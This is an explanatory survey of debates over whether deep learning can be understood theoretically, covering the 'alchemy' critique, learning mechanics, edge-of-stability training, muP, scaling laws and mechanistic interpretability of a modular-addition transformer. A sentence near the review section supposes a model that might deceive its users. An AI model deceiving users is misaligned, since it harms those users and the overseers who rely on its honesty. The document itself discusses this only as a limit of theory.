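Similar worries had caused an argument the year before. In December 2017, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference then known as NIPS, gave its Test of Time award to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper. Synced (2017) reported that Rahimi, who worked at Google, told the audience, "Machine learning has become alchemy." Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains "alchemy" as tricks that work well in practice but people understand very poorly. The post applies the same word to cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theoretical basis.

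In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before a theory of flight. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because he said the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked well in practice but came with no guarantee that training would converge. He wrote that using only methods one can analyse is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

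This is a good defence of building things that nobody understands yet, and LeCun agreed that theory had not caught up with practice. His image of the street light also fits the pattern that Charles described a few months later. A physicist who studies networks with the tools of physics is looking where those tools work, and may or may not find the explanation there.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that their call for rigour had mainly been a call for better experiments, not more theory. They wanted experiments like those physicists run, in which researchers change one thing to find out what causes an effect. They thought machine learning researchers too often tried things until something worked or beat a benchmark, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. They did not mean "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemy had produced practical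 results.

In one example, Rahimi and Recht attribute the success of gradient descent to the way engineers choose architectures. Engineers adjust their architectures until gradient descent or a closely related method can train them, so the ones that survive are the ones that suit it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that gradient descent has some special ability to learn, which might seem to be the case because a faster training method can reach a lower error on the training data and still do worse on new data. A theorist who looks only at successful networks could mistake the selection of architectures for a property of the algorithm.

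They also corrected an example from their own talk. They had cited a training failure caused by a small change in rounding as evidence that gradient descent was unstable. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, an invalid value that made the program divide by zero. They stood by two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution.

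### Equations that do not support the claim

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, gave more specific examples of how a weak explanation can look strong. They borrowed the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. Such writing may contain correct mathematics and a plausible claim in English but leave it unclear whether the mathematics supports the claim. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth.

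Lipton and Steinhardt's main example of speculation presented as explanation is the original account of why batch normalization works. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training and often makes training work better. The paper that introduced it said it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes during training in how the values inside the network are distributed. But there are many ways to measure the difference between two distributions, and the paper never specified which one. A later paper nevertheless described internal covariate shift as a well-known obstacle to training. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work suggesting that the explanation may be wrong.

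This example shows one way a wrong lens can fit almost every time. If nobody has specified how to measure the shift, someone who finds no reduction with one measure can try another. With a specified measure, an experiment could have counted against the explanation.

The paper that introduced Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, included a theorem that it converges when the loss function is convex, which roughly means shaped like a single bowl. The loss functions of neural networks are much more complicated, so the theorem did not cover Adam's intended use. Other researchers later showed that the proof was also wrong. Adam still worked well in practice, and its success did not depend on the theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt call such additions spurious theorems, and Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with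 the paper's algorithm.

Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss a claim that was hard to classify as either mathematics or observation. A well-known paper argued that training is difficult because of saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, rather than because of local minima. In support, it cited a physics result about random landscapes with many dimensions, in which nearly all local minima are about as low as the lowest one. The paper stated no specific theorem, so the claim was hard to check or even to identify precisely. Lipton and Steinhardt read it as partly a numerical finding that the gap between these minima and the lowest one is small for typical settings, rather than a claim that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. To apply the result to a neural network, a reader needs to know which claim is meant and needs a reason to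 think that the network's loss resembles a random landscape.

Better practice is not especially difficult. The paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, compares it at length to sexual reproduction, but does so in a section labelled as motivation, so readers would not mistake the comparison for a result. Researchers can also remove the parts of a method one at a time to see which ones matter. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study which found that improvements credited to complicated new architectures came from more careful tuning. In that study, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best when all the designs were tuned equally well.

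Their paper is an opinion piece with hand-picked examples, many from researchers they admire, and it does not estimate how common these faults are. They suggest the faults were becoming more frequent, but say this is speculation. The examples show that published mathematics about a network may explain nothing about it, but they don't show that this is true of most such work.

### A theory of prime numbers

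Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, made up a bad theory to show how easily such a theory can fit the data. They took published examples of two puzzling effects, grokking and double descent. Grokking is a delayed jump in a network's performance on new data. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as researchers make the network larger. Traditional statistics would predict the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall.

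They rounded the networks' parameters and counted how many were prime numbers. In both examples, the count closely tracked the networks' performance on new data, even though they computed it without the correct answers for those data. They then offered an impressive-sounding mechanism, in which "hidden arithmetic symmetries" in the training data favour prime-valued weights. A researcher who believed this might try to improve networks by controlling the number of primes in them.

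Network A shows why that would be pointless. As written, none of its nine parameters is a prime number. If we double the two input weights of its first hidden unit and halve that unit's output weight, the formula becomes

A = ½ ReLU(2x1 + 2x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network now contains two prime numbers and gives exactly the same output for every input. The same method works in any ReLU network, so the number of primes can change while the behaviour stays the same. This test is better evidence on whether primes explain performance than another graph in which the two rise together.

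Jeffares and van der Schaar call explanations like the prime-number theory narrow ad hoc hypotheses. Researchers devise such a hypothesis to explain one effect they have already seen, and it has no reliable consequences anywhere else. The idea comes from Karl Popper, who objected to changes that only restore a theory's agreement with an experiment. Researchers can instead use a puzzling effect to improve a broad explanatory theory. Double descent, for example, seemed to contradict the principle that a model does worse on new data once it becomes too complex. Attempts to resolve the conflict led researchers to ask whether the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity, a question that matters well beyond double descent.

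Jeffares and van der Schaar apply the same standard to the complete mathematical description of a network. Together with the loss, this description lets anyone calculate how training will change each weight, so in a sense it explains every effect perfectly. They still count it as the narrowest explanation of all, because for many open problems it provides no general principle that helps anyone build or improve another network. Unlike the prime-number theory, it is exactly right about what the network will do, and they object only that it doesn't carry over to anything else.

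Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations largely by their usefulness, which is open to dispute because some people study networks out of curiosity and nobody can be sure in advance which theory will prove useful. They answer that most deep learning researchers do want their work to be useful eventually, and that a rough guess about usefulness is still better than a random one. But a theory can explain something without being useful. A correct theory of grokking might predict exactly when it happens in small networks and still not help engineers, who rarely meet the effect in practice. For the question of understanding, Jeffares and van der Schaar's demand that a theory predict results beyond the case that inspired it is more relevant than their demand for practical value.

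Their criticism covers a limited part of the field because they chose effects that seldom appear in real applications. The three papers that introduced double descent, grokking and a third such effect had a combined 7,272 citations by June 2025. That is a lot of attention for rare effects, but it is little evidence about theories of ordinary training.

### Why the label of alchemy has lasted

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) asks why people still call deep learning "alchemy" when nobody uses the word for medicine or neuroscience, which also rely on incomplete theories. He answers that other sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule. When a network behaves oddly, the cause might lie in single units, how layers interact, the training method, the data or a mixture of these, and often nobody knows where to look first. Networks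 also learn their own features, which people cannot readily interpret, whereas a physicist can describe an electron by its mass and spin.

Theorists of deep learning have one advantage over physicists, whose equations may fail to match the world. A network is made of mathematics, so its equations describe it exactly. Nguyen concludes that the main limit on prediction is how hard the system is for people to follow. He also thinks researchers make most discoveries by exploring and seldom by confirming predictions. This leaves several plausible explanations for the same behaviour, many proposed only after the fact, which is close to the situation Charles described in 2018.

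Rahimi and Recht had asked for justifications better than "because it worked", but according to Nguyen, the field has done well largely without them. Engineers can keep improving a system by changing it and measuring it again on a standard test, even if nobody can say why it improves. He argues that such testing has replaced understanding in AI, whereas in aeronautics it adds to what engineers already understand. Success on the tests is therefore little evidence that any of the theories is right.

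Nguyen names two bodies of work that make predictions well beyond the cases they started from. The first is scaling laws, which describe how the loss at the end of training falls as researchers add data, computing power or parameters. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, so a company can forecast a large network's final loss before paying to train it, although researchers are still revising their exact form. The second is the study of networks with infinitely wide layers, which make the mathematics of training much simpler. This work has predicted how the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changes as a network grows. The equivalence with Gaussian processes on Charles's list belongs to the same family of results, so at least one of the lenses of 2018 is related to work whose predictions could have failed.

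## The case for a mathematical theory of training

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the pieces of such a theory already exist. They call the theory learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. During training, a network moves through the space of possible weights, and gradients act as the forces. Scaling laws and infinitely wide networks are only part of their evidence.

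### What such a theory would predict

Like people who think the equations are enough, Simon and colleagues start from the fact that researchers can read the whole training recipe and record every weight at every step. They see complexity as the obstacle to understanding, since billions of weights affect one another, small changes in settings can alter the result, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

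Proponents of a mathematical theory of training want to predict totals and averages, such as the loss, rather than individual weights. They also prefer accurate predictions of typical behavior over worst-case guarantees. A guarantee that a network's error will stay below 60% may be correct, but it does little to explain why the error is 5%.

Simon and colleagues list seven qualities that learning mechanics should have. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the training recipe and eventually explains any assumptions it makes. It should be mathematical, predictive, intuitive and useful to engineers. It should also be comprehensive, covering the training process, the hidden layers and the final weights together, but not in every detail, because a theory that included everything would be useless. It should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

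Predictiveness and humility matter most for the Rorschach critique, because a theory with both gives other people a way to show that it is wrong. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will probably fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Networks A and B, the two handwritten solutions to exclusive or, may well be among them.

The evidence falls under five headings, each with a counterpart in physics.

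| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without any non-linear step | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which some quantity becomes infinite | Infinitely wide layers | The ideal gas law |
| Simple laws that researchers found by measurement | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Rules for how training settings act | A learning rate that suits networks of any width | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether flow in a pipe is turbulent |
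| Behaviour that very different networks share | Similar internal representations | Different materials that behave alike near a phase change |

A list of a field's successes is bound to be favourable when people who work in the field compile it, and Jeremy Cohen, one of the fourteen, also led some of the research. The individual results are a better guide than the list to how much the theory can do.

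### Why a network can learn strong patterns first

A linear network has no ReLU or other non-linear step, so it cannot learn the exclusive-or function. Training one with several layers is still a non-linear problem, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this problem completely for some cases in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013).

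The smallest case has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. If the two weights are a and b, the output is abx. Suppose the correct output is sx, so that training should bring the product ab to the target s, and let the loss be ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each rate is the remaining error multiplied by the other weight. When both weights are close to zero, both change slowly, even though the error is large. If they start out equal, they stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, so that a² = b² = u, gives

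du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

The time it takes for u to grow from u0 to u1 is therefore

t = (1/2s) ln[u1(s − u0) / (u0(s − u1))]

Suppose a network has two separate patterns to learn, with targets of 4 and 1, and the product of the weights for each starts at 0.001. The network reaches half of the stronger target at time 1.04 and half of the weaker one at time 3.45. At time 1.61, it has learned 99% of the stronger pattern and only about 2% of the weaker one. The loss falls steeply from about 8.5 to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then falls again. Someone who saw only the loss curve might think training had stalled on the plateau.

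This order comes from having two layers. With a single weight w, the rate of change would be s − w, and w would reach half its target at about time 0.69 whether the target was 4 or 1. The data determine the strengths, and because the weights of the two layers are multiplied, targets of different strengths take different times to learn.

In a larger linear network, the singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate pairs of patterns, each with its own strength. Each pair then follows its own copy of the equation above, provided that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable and that the starting weights keep the pairs from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with 32 items, each described by 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small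 random weights followed the predicted curves closely. A network with a non-linear function called tanh behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this was likely to depend on the problem.

The linear case gives a possible explanation of why ordinary networks might learn some things before others. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which non-linear networks learned simpler functions first, though "simpler" is a looser notion than the strength s. *Neural networks* (2023), a textbook chapter, describes the gold standard of understanding as an exact solution for networks of any depth and any data, which no one has found. It also reports that linear networks reproduce the general pattern of infants' conceptual development, in which broad distinctions gradually divide into finer ones. This is weaker evidence than a numerical match would be, because many other models could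 produce the same pattern.

The two rate equations also imply that a² − b² stays constant as the weights change during training. Simon and colleagues explain that ReLU networks have similar conserved quantities, which follow from the kind of rescaling that changed the number of primes in network A without changing its outputs. For a single ReLU unit, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of its input weights and bias, minus the square of its output weight. For the first hidden unit of network A, it equals 1 before the rescaling and 7.75 after.

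Gradient descent with very small steps therefore could not move from one version to the other. Ordinary training takes larger steps, which break the rule slightly and predictably. A theory of training can help explain why a network ended up with one set of weights when another would have worked just as well, which no test of the network's outputs could explain.

### Training at the edge of stability

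In practice, gradient descent takes discrete steps, scaled by the learning rate η. On a bowl-shaped loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, one step changes x to (1 − ηS)x. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps to the other side of the bowl but lands closer to the bottom. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and each jump lands farther out. Training is unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η.

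A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Its sharpness is the curvature in the direction where it curves most, which equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix. Standard analyses of gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because training would otherwise seem bound to fail.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness and found that this assumption was wrong. The sharpness usually rose during training until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They saw this in eleven networks, each trained with two loss functions to classify 5,000 small photographs, and in a small language model and three standard image classifiers.

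One of these classifiers shows why engineers could not avoid the unstable region. When Cohen and colleagues trained it with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep training stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, which is stable only up to a sharpness of 12.5, training took 329 steps.

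They also changed the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. Rahimi and Recht had called for this kind of experiment, which changes one thing and has a definite expected result. The learning rate fixed the threshold, 2/η, in advance, so nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the data. In 2021, though, nobody could explain the finding or say what stopped the loss from growing without limit.

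A loss with two variables shows the main idea of the later answer. Let the loss be ½yx², where x is the position across a valley and y is both the position along the valley and the curvature across it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If training starts at x = 1 and y = 21, x swings from side to side by growing amounts. But the slope in the y direction is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every step also lowers the curvature. After ten steps, the swings have grown to about 1.8 and the curvature has fallen just below 20, so the swings start to shrink. A standard analysis misses this self-correction because it treats the curvature as fixed.

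In real networks, training also tends to push the sharpness up. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, worked out the average path that results from these two effects. When the weights swing in a single direction, the path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here w stands for all the weights, and ∇L and ∇S are the directions in which the loss and the sharpness rise fastest. The number σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues calculate it as the one value that cancels the sharpness's tendency to rise. A more general version covers swings in several directions at once.

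The equation was tested on several kinds of network, including an image classifier that reached its threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. For the rest of the run, the classifier's weights stayed close to the path the equation predicted and drifted far from the path predicted by the usual approximation, which assumes infinitely small steps. The equation also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of swings that had looked erratic.

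The derivation assumes that the sharpness will not rise above 2/η, so it does not predict this limit. The path and the size of the swings are predictions, because the assumption does not guarantee that they will match the experiments. Wolfram suggested that we might be able to trace every step of such a system without finding a general account of it. These experiments are a counterexample for one aspect of training, because an average follows a simple equation even when the individual steps look chaotic.

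Using the equation requires the network, the loss and the data, and ordinary gradient descent can find where training leads with less computation. The equation is useful because it separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher learning rate moves the weights faster and also confines them to regions where the loss curves less. Someone who knows this can predict how a run would change with a different learning rate, which is the kind of understanding Lillicrap and Kording had in mind when they argued for knowing the recipe.

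Cohen and colleagues derived the equation informally, and its predictions get worse at high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. It covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Engineers nearly always use a small random batch instead, and then the sharpness doesn't settle at any known value. The equation also doesn't explain why sharpness tends to rise. Simon and colleagues report a proof for linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

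### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Choosing a good learning rate usually takes many trial runs, which are expensive for a large model. Engineers would like to tune a small model and reuse its learning rate for the large one, but when networks are set up in the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

As a simplified example, suppose n hidden units all have outputs of about 1, and a learning rate of 0.01 changes each output weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the network's output. With 100 units, one step raises the output by about 1. With 10,000 units, the same step raises it by about 100, which would probably wreck training. A learning rate of 1/n would raise the output by about 1 in both cases.

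Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to the whole network. Mathematicians write settings such as the learning rate as a base value multiplied by a power of the width, η = η0 × widthᶜ, and look for exponents c that still give useful training when the width becomes infinite. According to Simon and colleagues, whenever the chosen exponents neither stall training nor make it diverge, the hidden units either keep essentially the features they started with or learn new ones. The neural tangent kernel, a well-known theory of very wide networks, describes the first case. μP produces the second, which is better for most tasks because they require feature learning.

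Networks of ordinary size also show both kinds of behaviour. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to imitate one with three. When they scaled the larger network's output by a factor of 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions the three units used. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly moved but the loss still fell, so a falling loss curve alone would not distinguish the two cases.

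The main evidence for μP comes from a 2022 experiment by Greg Yang and colleagues. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, of different widths on a collection of Wikipedia text, and tried a range of learning rates at each width. With the standard setup, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. With μP it stayed almost the same, so researchers could use experiments on narrow models, which take less compute to train, to predict a good learning rate for wide ones.

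μP is a rule that mathematicians derived for infinitely wide networks, and it led to a prediction about finite ones that could easily have failed. It is therefore a better answer to the Rorschach critique than a theory that only redescribes known results. In this case, it also answers the doubt about whether theorems on infinite width are informative about ordinary networks.

But the proof doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. It describes what happens as the width grows without limit, while real models have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets. The theorem would still be true if the best learning rate settled only at widths that nobody will ever build. For the method to be useful, the best learning rate has to settle quickly as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 which suggest that it does, because a few summary measures of the network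 stabilise early and largely determine the best settings. They describe these studies as steps towards closing the gap in the explanation.

Similar rules exist for other settings. For plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. For adaptive methods such as Adam, theorists have argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. The rule for depth is less settled. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth leads to a different limit than dividing it by the square root of the depth. Transformers in the two limits reach noticeably different solutions, and it is unclear which limit matters more.

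Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a real network as a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with grid cells. They admit that nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that engineers could not get any other way.

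### Laws that nobody can yet derive

Scaling laws are the most widely used regularity on the list, and the one theory has explained least. Within a family of architectures, they are power laws, and the exponent describes how quickly the final loss falls. Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal. For example, if the loss were proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, halving it would take about 1,000 times as many parameters. If the exponent were −0.05, it would take about a million times as many.

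Companies measure the exponents of scaling laws on small models. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings, though they note recent progress. Theorists variously attribute the laws to the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, to how networks pack many features into few units, or to power laws already present in the task. Architecture and training method may also matter.

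Charles's critique seems to apply here, because several mathematical theories account for the same straight line on a graph. Any theory that produces a power law will fit the general shape, so the shape can't help anyone choose among them. Calculating the exponent could, because rival theories would usually give different values, and Simon and colleagues call this the decisive test. Kepler's laws were also unexplained until Newton derived them from gravity, which shows that an unexplained law can lead to a theory but doesn't guarantee that this one will.

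The evidence that different networks behave alike also still consists mostly of observations. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If networks do converge this way, a theory could describe what they have in common and ignore the rest. However, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and that nobody knows how far it extends. The sweep of exclusive-or networks shows the difficulty on a small scale, because a single recipe led to six different solutions.

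### Replies to sceptics

Simon and colleagues concede that practitioners make little use of theory in their daily deep learning work, and they respond to several reasons for expecting this to continue, including that capable people have tried for decades without success. They answer that large, successful networks are recent and have given theorists many new effects to measure, that more people from more fields now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a fair reason not to treat past failure as decisive, although it would apply equally well to a project that was never going to succeed.

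Other sceptics point out that the systems theorists do understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that they do not expect a complete theory of language models soon, and that in the meantime they hope for "local theories" of individual aspects, such as how to set the learning rate. One such theory, μP, is useful even though it does not explain anything a model has learned.

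Some people who care mainly about a model's high-level behaviour, such as its abilities and apparent goals, think a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain it. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and compare them loosely to Marr's three levels. They also hope theory can test assumptions interpretability researchers rely on, for instance that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space.

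They also consider the possibility that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They think that progress is more likely to come from people working with AI, at least for a time, and that people will be able to oversee these systems more easily if they can follow the theory. This reply depends on forecasts about AI and does not bear on whether a theory is possible.

### Objections from a 2026 review

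*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that Simon and colleagues argue better that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer is not convinced of any of the three claims. The reviewer calls the paper a manifesto for a research programme, but recommends it as an overview and praises it for stating a case that others can challenge.

The reviewer's main scientific objection is that most results explain facts that were already known. This is true of much of the work. Cohen and colleagues observed the edge of stability before anyone could explain it properly, and engineers were using scaling laws before theorists could explain them. But a theory that explains a known effect can also make new predictions about individual cases. The central-flow equation predicted the path of particular training runs, including the size of their swings, and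 any of those predictions could have been wrong. The prime-number theory made no comparable predictions beyond the examples it started from.

The objection is stronger for the linear networks. Two linear layers are enough to produce the plateaus and sudden improvements that researchers had already seen in simulations, but the formula gives exact times only under assumptions that ordinary networks do not meet.

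*Quick Paper Review* names μP as the notable exception to the theory's lack of practical use, but discounts it on the grounds that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or with a much simpler model. The reviewer also reports that deep learning engineers have said in conversation that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. This evidence is informal, but it agrees with what Simon and colleagues admit about daily practice. Even if engineers needed only a few lines of algebra about linear layers to predict how the learning rate should change, that simpler model would still be a mathematical theory.

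The objection that matters most for the question of understanding is that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. The reviewer concludes that even a complete success would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues would agree about this limit, since they leave questions of meaning to interpretability, but they would probably deny that it disqualifies the theory. Meteorologists can understand how storms form without knowing the history of every drop of rain. But an accurate prediction of a particular model's average loss would not help someone find out whether that model will deceive its users.

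### Whether a theory of data is needed instead

One commenter on the review considered the theory of deep learning fairly impressive, but thought it failed to connect with the largest language models. The commenter argued that if such sophisticated mathematics about the learning process explains so little about these models, the important complexity is probably in the data. The failure of a less developed theory would have been weaker evidence for that conclusion.

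The commenter compared this to the study of brains, where understanding single neurons is necessary and also shows how much of a brain's complexity must come from how neurons are organised. Another comparison was with materials. Nearly any collection of molecules can behave like a gas, but the point at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on its details. On this view, most successes of deep learning theory so far concern generic properties, such as keeping signals from dying out or exploding as they pass through the layers.

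The commenter also gave an example of what a theory of data would need to explain. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how researchers could work this out from the tasks' loss functions alone. Current descriptions of the structure that similar tasks share are too vague to test easily.

In reply, the reviewer doubted that the recent mathematics deserved credit for ruling out unpromising approaches. Theory was already sophisticated in 2016, when a well-known result showed that networks can learn random labels, from which nothing generalises. Any account of generalisation therefore had to refer to what the network was learning. The reviewer also pointed out that fairly simple models of how networks store many features had led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses, and considered these models more productive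 than all of deep learning theory.

The reviewer then asked why a theory of data should be any more useful, or why there must be a satisfying explanation at all. The commenter had cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every possible kind of data, so success must depend on structure in the data. The reviewer answered that success must also depend on the learner, since a rock does not generalise however much data it receives.

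Simon and colleagues anticipated the argument about data and answered that a theory of data and a theory of learning are both necessary. The linear network supports this answer in a case simple enough to check. A theory of data alone would give the strengths 4 and 1 but not the order of learning, because a single-layer network trained on the same data would reach half of each target at the same time. A theory of learning alone would give the equation but not the learning times, which depend on the strengths.

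For natural language, nobody knows which few numbers would correspond to 4 and 1, or whether a few would be enough. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem. They point to regularities that many kinds of data share, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages. Statistics like these might be enough to predict how quickly the loss falls. But a language model also has to learn facts that these statistics don't include, such as that balloons are often made of rubber. Lillicrap and Kording thought no short principle could supply that fact.

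## The view that understanding means finding the algorithm in the weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know how a single trained network does specific things, such as adding two numbers or connecting balloons with clowns. They look for the variables the network computes internally and try to work out the steps that combine them. In their view, someone who can name those variables and steps understands the network, much as a programmer understands software after turning its machine code back into readable source code. A theory of training might accurately predict the network's loss without explaining how it does any of these things.

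*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines this understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Predicting what a network will do on any input is much harder than controlling it a little better, and researchers later split over which to aim for.

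### Features, circuits and causal intervention

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. If a test fails, researchers look for a better way to divide the network or a better account of what the parts do.

A feature is an internal quantity that stands for something people can recognise, such as the sum of the inputs in network A. A circuit is a group of features whose connections produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit with causal interventions, in which they change an internal value while the network is running and see what happens to the output. Removing a value, for example by setting it to zero, is called ablation.

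A single ablation can distinguish networks A and B, the two solutions to exclusive or. If we hold the second hidden unit of network A at 0, the output for (1, 1) changes from 0 to 2, and the other three outputs stay the same. This fits the idea that the unit cancels the excess when both inputs are 1. If we do the same in network B, the output for (1, 1) stays at 0, but the output for (0, 1) changes from 1 to 0.

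Single units are harder to interpret in a large network, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is spread over many units. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations with a form of sparse coding. Charles considered sparse coding as an explanation of what a network's layers do, whereas interpretability researchers use it to interpret those layers. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that some of the patterns sparse autoencoders find mean nothing to people.

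### How waves can add numbers

The field's standard example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count starts again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network eventually gave the right answer for nearly all the rest.

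The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights turns addition into rotation. With p numbers, it places the number a on a circle at ka/p of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The coordinates of that point are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). To add b, it rotates the point by another kb/p of a turn. A full turn brings the point back to where it started, just as counting past p − 1 returns to 0 under the modulo rule.

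The network can do the rotation by multiplying and adding coordinates, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar rule holds for the sine. The attention and hidden layers carry out this step approximately. The last layer then gives every possible answer c a score, which is a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the right answer. The last layer can compute these terms using only weighted sums, because the sine and cosine of 2πkc/p are fixed numbers for each c.

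If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, then a + b is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. The table gives the score of each answer for the three possible frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
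| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Adding more frequencies widens the gap, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With 113 numbers, the gap for k = 1 would be tiny, since the neighbours would score 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

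### The evidence that the network uses them

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so a description in waves would have fitted whatever the network had learned. This one is informative because it needs so few waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a significant share in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later layers used five of those.

Nanda and colleagues then altered the trained network in several ways and measured its loss after each change. The "ten directions" in the table are patterns of activity in the hidden layer, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each key frequency.

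| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove all other frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

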